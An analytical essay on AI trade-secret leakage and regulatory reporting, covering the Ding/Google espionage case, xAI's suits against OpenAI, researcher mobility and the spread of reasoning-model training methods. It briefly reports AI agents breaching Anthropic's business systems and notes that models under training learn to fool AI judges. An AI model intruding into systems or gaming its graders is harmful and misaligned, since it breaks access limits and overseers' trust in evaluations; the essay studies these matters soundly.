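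While he was copying the files, Ding was also getting involved with technology startups in China. In June 2022, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company, wrote to him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's potential investors. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November, the startup programme MiraclePlus agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for a seven per cent stake. Ding also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

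Google did not detect any of the copying until early December 2023, when it noticed Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier copying, which had begun 19 months before and ended almost eight months before. Google already had the evidence because it had been logging employees' file transfers.

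Google went to the FBI within days, according to The Wire China, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024. Because Google reported the theft, the public has an itemised account of it, compared with only a few paragraphs about OpenAI's.

### The verdict and what followed

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that the documents let him skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had told potential investors he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology.

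The defence said that Ding had never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, and that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. According to the indictment, Google limited the trade secrets themselves to staff whose jobs involved the subject, and the jury accepted that Google had protected them reasonably. But if the defence's figure is even roughly right for the less sensitive documents, a competent spy would have had a very large number of people to recruit from.

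Judge Vince Chhabria first upheld the theft verdict, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The problem was that the thefts behind the charges ended in April 2023, but the government's evidence about Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in that government.

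On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the amount as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers had argued that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

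MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his conviction and that the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly "engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, which leaves open whether the company ever built anything with the files. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

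### How the stolen material compares with a report

Ding's files were more precise than anything a regulator has asked for. Neither state's filings nor Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics cover how the parts of a chip communicate or how software assigns work to thousands of chips. The files were also highly credible, since Google's engineers wrote them for colleagues who had to build things from them. I doubt anyone can reconcile this case with the claim that a formal report is precise and believable in a way no stolen document can be.

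A rival with all 14,000 pages of the stolen files would know a great deal about how to build a data centre like Google's, but it would probably learn little about how Google divides its computing power between training and experiments, or how much of its research AI agents do. The files would barely help a rival decide whether to let agents run most of its own experiments, so a report that answered that question would be worth nearly as much to it as if Ding had never copied anything.

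If the report instead described the layout of Google's computing clusters, a rival with the stolen files would already have most of what it contained, so that part of the report would add little exposure. MIRI's request for new training techniques falls in between, because the stolen software documents might cover some of them.

The 2024 indictment charged Ding with stealing design specifications for version 6 of the TPU on dates no later than 17 April 2023. Anyone who read it could conclude that Google had such specifications by then, so the prosecution itself disclosed a strategic fact. The indictment did not reveal how the chip worked, but unlike a rumour about Google's next chip, it was an official source and gave a date by which the specifications existed. The 2025 indictment described the same area by broad category and left out the version numbers.

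*Forum messages* have the opposite weakness. Suppose an OpenAI researcher wrote that an AI agent had run a set of experiments overnight with promising results, a colleague doubted it, and the discussion ended there. A thief who read this wouldn't know whether the team repeated the test, other teams tried it, or the company changed its plans. A date on the message would show when the remark was made, but would be little help in working out when the method went into use, if it ever did. The thief could learn most of this from a report stating that agents ran 40 per cent of all experiments in a given quarter.

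A large enough collection of messages could partly substitute for a report. Staff who argue about a technique give reasons and mention what failed, which a report full of percentages would leave out. A thief with a year of such discussions might understand the company's research better than a regulator with four quarterly filings. The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum may have had that much or only a handful of threads, and how well the messages could replace a report depends almost entirely on how many there were.

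Two incidents in October 2026 came closer to the material that reports to regulators would contain. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it exposed no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. If Cathedral's account of the internal messages is right, its agents reached the same kind of material as the OpenAI hacker. Salary records are also sensitive because they can hint at research strategy by showing whom a company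 values most.

In the same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, but a microphone in an executive meeting would pick up strategic information from people in a position to know it, including budgets, schedules and opinions about what is working. Those people would also guess, exaggerate and change their minds, so a listener would still have to work out which remarks became policy.

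### From known thefts to what rivals know

Ding's case supports the view that a determined foreign state could already hold a great deal of internal material. Google restricted access to its buildings, monitored data leaving its network and limited what employees could reach from China. Ding, an engineer there, still copied files for almost a year, and the company found the main theft only after he had advertised his startup in public. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the court describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." A trained agent who kept quiet and stayed in the job might have gone undetected for much longer.

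These cases can't tell us how many thefts go undetected, because we don't know what share companies catch. If they catch half, there is about one undetected theft for each known one, but if they catch one in a hundred, there are ninety-nine. Companies also choose whether to disclose the thefts they find. OpenAI chose not to disclose the forum theft, and neither California's nor New York's incident rules would require it to do so today.

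File thefts are also a poor guide to how strategic facts leak. Ding's copying left a trail in Google's logs, but an employee who tells a friend at a competitor that her company has moved half its chips to experiments leaves no record. We therefore can't infer how often such facts leak from the absence of prosecutions. The possibility that they leak unnoticed supports the view that reports expose little better than the theft cases do.

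Still, neither case shows that an established competitor or a foreign government learned anything. OpenAI's executives thought that their hacker was a private individual. Ding ran the company that stood to gain from the files he stole, so they did reach someone who wanted to compete with Google, but the trial produced no sign that he had passed them to a larger company or to the state. The investors who backed his company, Zhisuan, may have been paying for his experience at Google as much as for any document. To conclude from these cases that rivals already know what a report would contain, one has to assume that better-organised thieves have stolen those particular facts in many other thefts.

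Even frequent theft can leave large gaps in what a rival knows. Suppose a report would contain ten facts, and a rival has an 80 per cent chance of already holding each one. If the facts leak independently, the rival can expect to hold eight, but it has only about an 11 per cent chance of holding all ten. If all ten sit in one spreadsheet that the rival has an 80 per cent chance of having stolen, its chance of holding all ten is also 80 per cent. Scattered forum messages are closer to the first case, and a budget file or board presentation is closer to the second. A count of thefts can't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't show which documents the thieves reached.

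Rivals also differ in what they learn from a leak. Whatever Ding took was on his own computer and in his own accounts, and another Chinese developer with far more chips and engineers may have learned nothing from it. A public report would reach that developer on the same day as everyone else, so it could do harm even if its contents had already leaked to Zhisuan. If only one foreign service obtained a confidential filing, the leak would be more like an ordinary theft in how few rivals it reached.

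A chip design from 2023 may still help someone who has never built a large AI cluster, but strategic facts go out of date so quickly that a rival relying on theft needs a source who stays in place. If reports were filed quarterly, the rival would need to gain access to the regulator four times a year, or breach it once and keep that access.

Thefts from developers also raise the chance that a confidential report gets out. The regulator holds one copy and the developer keeps another, and writing the report may require the developer to gather information scattered across teams into a few pages. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the regulator's copy and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of stealing the developer's. It then has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one. For the undecided rival who would gain 37.5 from the report, marginal exposure rises from 3.75 to about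 7.1. The increase disappears if the developer already compiles the same figures for its own executives, since a thief could have taken those without any reporting law.

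## Researchers who change employers, and what they tell each other

A researcher who leaves one AI company for another takes what she remembers with her, and in California taking the job is usually legal. If rivals already know what a report would contain, they probably learned much of it from people like her. Courts have recently examined one such move, from xAI to OpenAI.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

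Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. (Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED (2026).) Li helped build and train the company's Grok models, and his work involved every part of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July, the day he received the last of the money from the sale. He resigned three days later.

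xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. It says he then admitted in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it.

In its complaint, xAI barely described the files, but claimed they covered technologies superior to ChatGPT's and could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base." If that is right, the files contained many algorithmic insights in exact, working form. A competitor could also have learned from them which methods xAI had chosen, but probably not how the company divided its chips between training and experiments.

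Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2 September 2025) barred Li from any generative AI role at a competitor. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff, so the judge evidently thought he could do damage by talking. Both bans would last only until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information, though Li would still remember what he knew. His confidentiality agreement would still bind him after that, but xAI would have no log to review if he broke it in conversation.

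OpenAI withdrew its offer after the order. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and his lawyer objected that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of poaching staff to get at their secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis from a Boston law firm. Several had dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted messaging app Signal. xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other material at around the time they accepted their offers.

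Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, xAI had to set out facts suggesting that OpenAI itself had improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or had induced someone to steal one. xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built anything from them or made the jobs conditional on them. The claim was especially weak for Li, because xAI's restraining order had kept him from starting work there.

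xAI asked for six months to investigate further. Lin refused and replied that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint that followed in March focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June, Lin dismissed that version too, this time without permission to amend it again. Asking a recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she found, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports.

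In July, xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The rulings for OpenAI did not decide the separate suit against Li.

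### What the rulings leave unmeasured

In both of OpenAI's victories, Lin applied a test for legal liability. A lot of useful information can move without meeting that test, so the victories don't show that little moved. As The Next Web describes the June ruling, xAI had at most alleged that OpenAI passively received information, which the Act does not prohibit. A company that passively receives an accurate account of a competitor's research learns as much as one that asked for it. Lin did not need to decide whether anyone at OpenAI learned anything from Li's presentation.

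Even a company with a stronger complaint would struggle to show that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden point out that a training pipeline is so complex that tracing one file's influence on a finished model may be impossible without access to the defendant's internal systems. In an earlier case, the self-driving car maker WeRide won an injunction partly because a competitor founded by its former chief executive had shown advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. That argument is harder to make about AI companies, which release new capabilities constantly, so courts will probably confirm only a small fraction of leaks.

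Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, alleging that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple vice-president, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" interviews. xAI's suit made no such allegation. OpenAI has said it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The case may establish when recruitment becomes theft, but it may reveal little about AI research because it concerns consumer devices.

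### Why researchers move so freely

In many places, an employer can make a new recruit promise not to join a competitor for a year or so after leaving. California courts won't enforce such agreements. They also reject the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, which elsewhere sometimes lets an employer block a move by showing that the new job would lead the employee to use its secrets. A California appeals court said in 2002 that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-compete agreements. Another held in 2010 that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, if she takes no files and keeps her confidentiality promises.

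The figures on movement are uneven, but most of them are high:

- All of xAI's original co-founders except Musk had left by June 2026, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.
- More than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI in July 2026, by Apple's count.
- SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. About two-thirds of OpenAI's recruits stayed for two years, compared with four-fifths of Anthropic's.

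If moves on that scale carry information, Anthropic would have learned far more about OpenAI from new recruits than OpenAI learned about Anthropic. The same reporting rule could therefore expose Anthropic more, because fewer of its staff had left and shared what they knew.

Moves to China are harder to count, though several have involved senior people. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, went to lead foundational AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers named on papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. About a quarter had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, and more than half had never trained or worked outside China. Former staff of American developers probably pass on much more to other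 American developers than to most Chinese ones. That weakens the claim that reports to regulators expose nothing new to China, the destination for leaks that worries governments most.

### Talk between people who stay put

Information also gets out through people who never change jobs. For RAND's study of how to protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 participants and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The participants rated human routes, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five levels of attacker considered, from amateurs to the most capable states. The major risks listed in the study include employees who share too much in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions.

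An amateur who can't break into a well-defended server can still try to get an engineer talking over a drink. The ratings therefore support the view that baseline leakage is high and that a rival doesn't need a spy agency to benefit from it. But these are 20 people's judgements of what an attacker could do. The study didn't count leaks or test whether a stranger at a conference could find out how a company divides its computing power.

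Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had sent its board a memo about security, made a much stronger claim in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series. He wrote that nobody needed an elaborate spying operation to steal the leading companies' secrets: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows." He thought stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

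The tenfold figure comes from the pace of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of computing power can do by about 3.2 each year, or half an order of magnitude, so two years of progress give a factor of ten. The figure therefore covers everything a leading company learns over a couple of years, and one loose remark would reveal only a small part of that. It also covers only insights, so a rival that learned exactly how OpenAI divided its chips would not get ten times as much out of its own chips.

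Aschenbrenner distinguished the basic idea behind a breakthrough, which many employees know, from the details needed to implement it. He thought perhaps only dozens of people at a company need those details. A guest at a party would mostly learn the idea.

Aschenbrenner concluded that companies should leak far less, although people who think reporting is harmless can cite him for how much already leaks. He wanted companies to vet the few dozen people who need the details, separate them from other staff and monitor them intensively, with government help against the most capable spies. He accepted that this would slow research, but argued that 90 per cent of the current pace with the secrets kept was better for the United States than full speed with everything stolen.

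His evidence that this could work came from quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies that competitors could copy. Several people told him that an hour of conversation with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet these firms keep their secrets and stay profitable, so small, valuable ideas don't have to leak, even when many employees could explain them.

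But many trading firms are in New York, Chicago or London, where they can pay a departing employee to stay away from competitors for months, an option that AI companies in California lack. By the time she joins a competitor, some of what she knows is out of date. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used the same method in Britain, holding some staff to non-compete agreements of up to a year. Like a delay in publishing a report, this protects figures that date quickly better than it protects lasting lessons.

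### How fast did secrets leak before AI?

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure such leakage by surveying 100 American firms chosen at random from 13 manufacturing industries. He asked each firm how long its rivals usually took to learn that it had decided to develop a major new product or process, and how long they took to learn in detail how the finished product or process worked.

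Rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had the details within about a year of its development. Since development often took three years or more, Mansfield thought the decision was more likely than not to leak before the project was half finished. The channels he named included staff who changed jobs, suppliers, customers, informal networks of engineers, patents and the dismantling of competitors' products.

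Mansfield's first figure is the closest thing to a measurement of how fast strategic facts leak. It suggests that they do leak, but that a report could still matter a good deal. Suppose a developer decides to hand most of its experiments to AI agents, and rivals would hear of this after 15 months. With a quarterly report, they might learn of it within three. The report would then reveal the decision a year before it would have leaked anyway, and by Aschenbrenner's estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples in a year.

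AI secrets may well leak faster than those of 1980s manufacturers, because many of the people who know them live in one city and change jobs often. But Mansfield found that processes tended to leak more slowly than products, partly because a firm can develop a process with less outside contact. Automated AI research is a process, so it may leak slowly too. His figures were also the firms' own estimates of what their rivals knew. A firm that never noticed a leak couldn't have dated it, and the survey did not measure how accurate the rivals' information was.

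For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, small plants that mostly make steel from scrap. All but one of the firms routinely traded know-how about their processes, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another mill who had probably solved it. Engineers gave these secrets away because the person they helped was expected to return the favour.

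Von Hippel used a simple model to show when trading know-how benefits both firms. Suppose two competitors each know one useful trick that the other doesn't. A trick earns a firm *r* if both firms know it, and *r* + *d* if only that firm does. Without a trade, each firm earns *r* + *d*. If they swap, each earns 2*r*. Swapping is therefore better for both whenever *r* is greater than *d*, so firms should trade knowledge that is useful but gives little extra advantage when kept secret.

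By this reasoning, AI researchers should talk freely about a fix for a common software bug and keep quiet about a breakthrough. Figures such as the split of computing power should also stay secret, since competitors can use them and a developer gains nothing by revealing its own. But in the model each firm makes a sensible decision about what to share, while at a party an employee decides. She gets the goodwill, or the pleasure of seeming well informed, and most of the harm falls on her employer. She may also not consider "our agents ran everything over the weekend" a trade secret. So the model probably underestimates how much people give away, especially about strategy.

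### What people carry well and what they carry badly

People are good at remembering ideas and the reasons for them. A researcher who spent a year on a method knows whether it worked, what the team tried first and why it gave up on the alternatives. A new employer can also ask her follow-up questions, which it couldn't do with a table of figures. Knowledge of failures is particularly easy to take to a new job, and it is hard to get elsewhere because companies seldom publish their failures. For example, if a rival is considering ten methods that would each cost $5 million to test, a recruit who knows that six of them failed can save it $30 million by naming them.

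People are much worse at passing on current numbers for a whole company. Most engineers have never seen the complete computing budget, and those who have will remember it only roughly. Senior managers are an exception, since they see all of it and may have helped to set it. An engineer might know that her own team uses agents for nearly everything, and wrongly assume that other teams do too. Her knowledge also goes out of date once she leaves, although a company that keeps recruiting from the same competitor can stay fairly up to date.

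In the earlier example of an undecided rival, a source who was right 90 per cent of the time was worth 18 to the rival, which left a report only 7 to add. A researcher who had worked directly on the method could easily be that reliable. So if a rival only wants to know whether a method works, recruiting the right person can replace most of what a report would offer.

Suppose instead that the rival recruits eight people from other teams, as many as xAI lost to OpenAI, and each is right only 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the rival should bet when at least five are favourable. Their combined advice is worth about 7, and a report would still add 18. If all eight repeat the same office rumour, the report still adds the full 25. One well-placed recruit can therefore reveal more than eight badly placed ones, so the number of people who moved is a poor measure of how much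 leaked.

A recruit's word is also less reliable than a formal report in that she faces no penalty for exaggerating her old team's success, and may have done so to get the job. But her new employer can test what she says about a method within weeks by watching her try to repeat it, which makes that part of her account more reliable than a report. Claims about how another company spends its money can't be tested this way.

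### If companies separated their secrets better

How much staff can reveal depends on how much their employers allow them to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make *compartmentalization* the central principle of their defences, so that fewer people have access to each insight and fewer still understand the whole. The third of their five security levels adds formal data classification and programmes to detect disloyal insiders, measures they think companies could begin now. The top two levels could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would slow research, and some might need the government's help.

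This kind of separation would reduce baseline leakage, so a report would add more. If separation cut the accuracy of the best available source from 90 per cent to 60, that source would become useless to the undecided rival, and a report would add the full 25. A regulator that judged a reporting rule safe because "everyone knows this already" would have to reconsider once developers fixed their security.

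Separating secrets still helps when the report is confidential. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the report, separation cuts the rival's expected gain from leaks and the report together from 18.7 to 2.5. If the report is public, the rival gets the full 25 with or without separation, and the developer has slowed its own research to protect a fact it then has to publish.

A reporting duty could also weaken the separation from inside the company. Whoever compiles the figures for the regulator would have a company-wide picture that most researchers lack, and in California a competitor can offer that person a job.

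## How the method behind reasoning models spread in 2024 and 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through hard problems at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. By the end of January 2025, two Chinese companies had published their own methods for building such models. No law had required anyone to report this work, but OpenAI's announcement resembled a report in some ways and may have helped its rivals decide which research to fund.

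### How the method works

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and becomes more likely to use the approaches that worked better. The problems need answers that a program can check, such as a number for an exam question or code that must pass a set of tests.

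*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, sets out one version in full. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program rewards each answer for being right and for keeping to a required layout. An algorithm called GRPO then compares the 16 with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so a developer needs problems that its model can solve some but not all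 of the time.

DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

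This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed that by alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, about 800,000 of them in one stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8 per cent on the same exam, barely more than R1-Zero, so the simplest part of the method had supplied nearly all of the mathematical ability.

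### From rumour to published recipe

Word of a discovery at OpenAI got out almost ten months before o1. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said staff had written to the board about a powerful new algorithm. The project was called Q*. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, a security news site, one source said it could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing resources. Reuters couldn't verify that claim.

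However, a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the project in an email to staff after Reuters got in touch, but this did not confirm a breakthrough. Some outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*. The method DeepSeek eventually used has no such search, so a rival that spent money on this guess could have built the wrong thing.

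The o1 announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), was far more useful to a competitor. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and that the process used data very efficiently. Two charts showed accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with the computing power spent on training and with the computing power spent on answering. On average o1 solved 74 per cent of the exam's problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. Anyone who paid for ChatGPT could try a preview version at once, so rivals did not have to rely on OpenAI's claims alone.

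OpenAI did not publish the algorithm behind o1, the training problems, the way it rewarded answers or the amount of computing power it used. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. It did publish a few samples of the raw reasoning, which showed competitors what successful reasoning looked like.

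DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek described how it had trained the model in an accompanying paper. That month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*. *LoongRL* (2025), a later paper on reasoning over long documents, cites both for using fixed rules to check answers.

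Once a method was public, other researchers could reproduce it in days. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) cites TinyZero, a minimal reproduction of R1-Zero that Pan and colleagues released by the end of January. TinyZero did not compete with R1, but it shows how much work a published method saves, since rivals who knew only that the method worked had taken four months to reproduce it.

### Why it took only four months

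Much of the groundwork was public before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models answer better when told to think step by step, and Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, many leading developers wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. DeepSeek and Moonshot could plausibly have reached the method without help from OpenAI.

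Independent discovery explains the timing less well. If each company had been equally likely to finish in any month of 2024 or 2025, the chance of both finishing in the same month would have been about 4 per cent, so the two dates were probably connected. The o1 announcement may have prompted both efforts. Both companies may also have recently trained base models good enough for the method to work, or one may have hurried to publish when it heard that the other was about to.

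A leak of OpenAI's method could also have reached both of them, but the press reports and DeepSeek's paper show no sign of one. DeepSeek's staff is mostly home-grown, which makes a leak through recruitment less likely, though one well-placed recruit would have been enough. The Q* rumour doesn't seem to have prompted rivals to act quickly, since none released a comparable model before o1. But DeepSeek's GRPO paper appeared less than three months after the Reuters story, and outsiders can't tell whether the story encouraged that work.

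The announcement explains the timing better than the rumour does. Before September 2024, a research manager with a limited number of chips had to weigh reinforcement learning against many other uses for them. Afterwards, the manager knew that the method worked and that accuracy kept rising with more computing power, which justified a large training run rather than a cautious trial. Developers still had to solve narrower technical problems, such as whether to reward each step of the reasoning or only the final answer. DeepSeek rewarded the answer, and it avoided using an AI model to judge reasoning problems because models under training tend to find ways to fool such judges.

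Public research probably made a fast response possible, and the announcement probably determined its timing. The evidence is circumstantial. DeepSeek's list of contributions credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding a model only for its final answers leads it to produce long chains of thought, but doesn't date their finding. If they made it before 12 September, the announcement had less effect on the timing.

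### DeepSeek's account of its training data

Copying is another possible shortcut. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models. In an appendix to the later, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have picked up knowledge from other companies' models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of this training.

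These statements cover the base model. DeepSeek says it made the examples that started R1's own training by collecting answers from R1-Zero, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so little of it was on the web to copy.

OpenAI's models may still have helped DeepSeek build R1. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, and DeepSeek writes that its base model's training data included a large amount of reasoning. If some of that came from OpenAI's models, they contributed to R1 whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended it. Outsiders can't measure the contribution without the training data.

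### What a report would have added, and when

People who think reports expose little can cite most of this history. After o1's launch, a formal report stating that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason would have revealed nothing OpenAI hadn't already announced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

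Even after the launch, a leaked report would have helped rivals if it had included how much computing power OpenAI used. OpenAI's charts showed that more computing power helped, but OpenAI didn't disclose the amount. If a rival had learned that OpenAI put, for example, a fifth of its training budget into reinforcement learning, it would have had a much better idea of how large a run to attempt.

Before o1 launched, even a vague report could have been useful to a rival. Suppose that OpenAI had its main result by the end of March 2024 and had to describe it in a quarterly filing. A rival that obtained the filing would have learned of the result more than five months before the launch. Two sentences without technical detail would have covered the most useful part of the o1 announcement, which was that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works and keeps working as computing power increases.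 That information would help most if a rival was undecided about pursuing the approach, and the contradictory stories about Q* had probably left several rivals undecided.

DeepSeek might not have gained the full five months. The base model it used for R1 came out only in December 2024, and DeepSeek concludes that the method also needs hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. An American competitor with a stronger model and more chips could have started immediately. In this case, early disclosure would have exposed OpenAI mainly to its closest competitors, some of which are based in the same city.

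OpenAI also chose when rivals learned that the method worked, and it waited until it had a product to sell. A duty to report unreleased research would have taken that choice away, unlike the transparency reports that California and New York require at release.

### How long a lead lasts

The time that downloadable models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough upper limit on how long secrets protect a lead. (Customers can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls.) If a downloadable model matches a closed model's score three months later, the downloadable model's developer has found, copied or worked around whatever secrets that score depended on.

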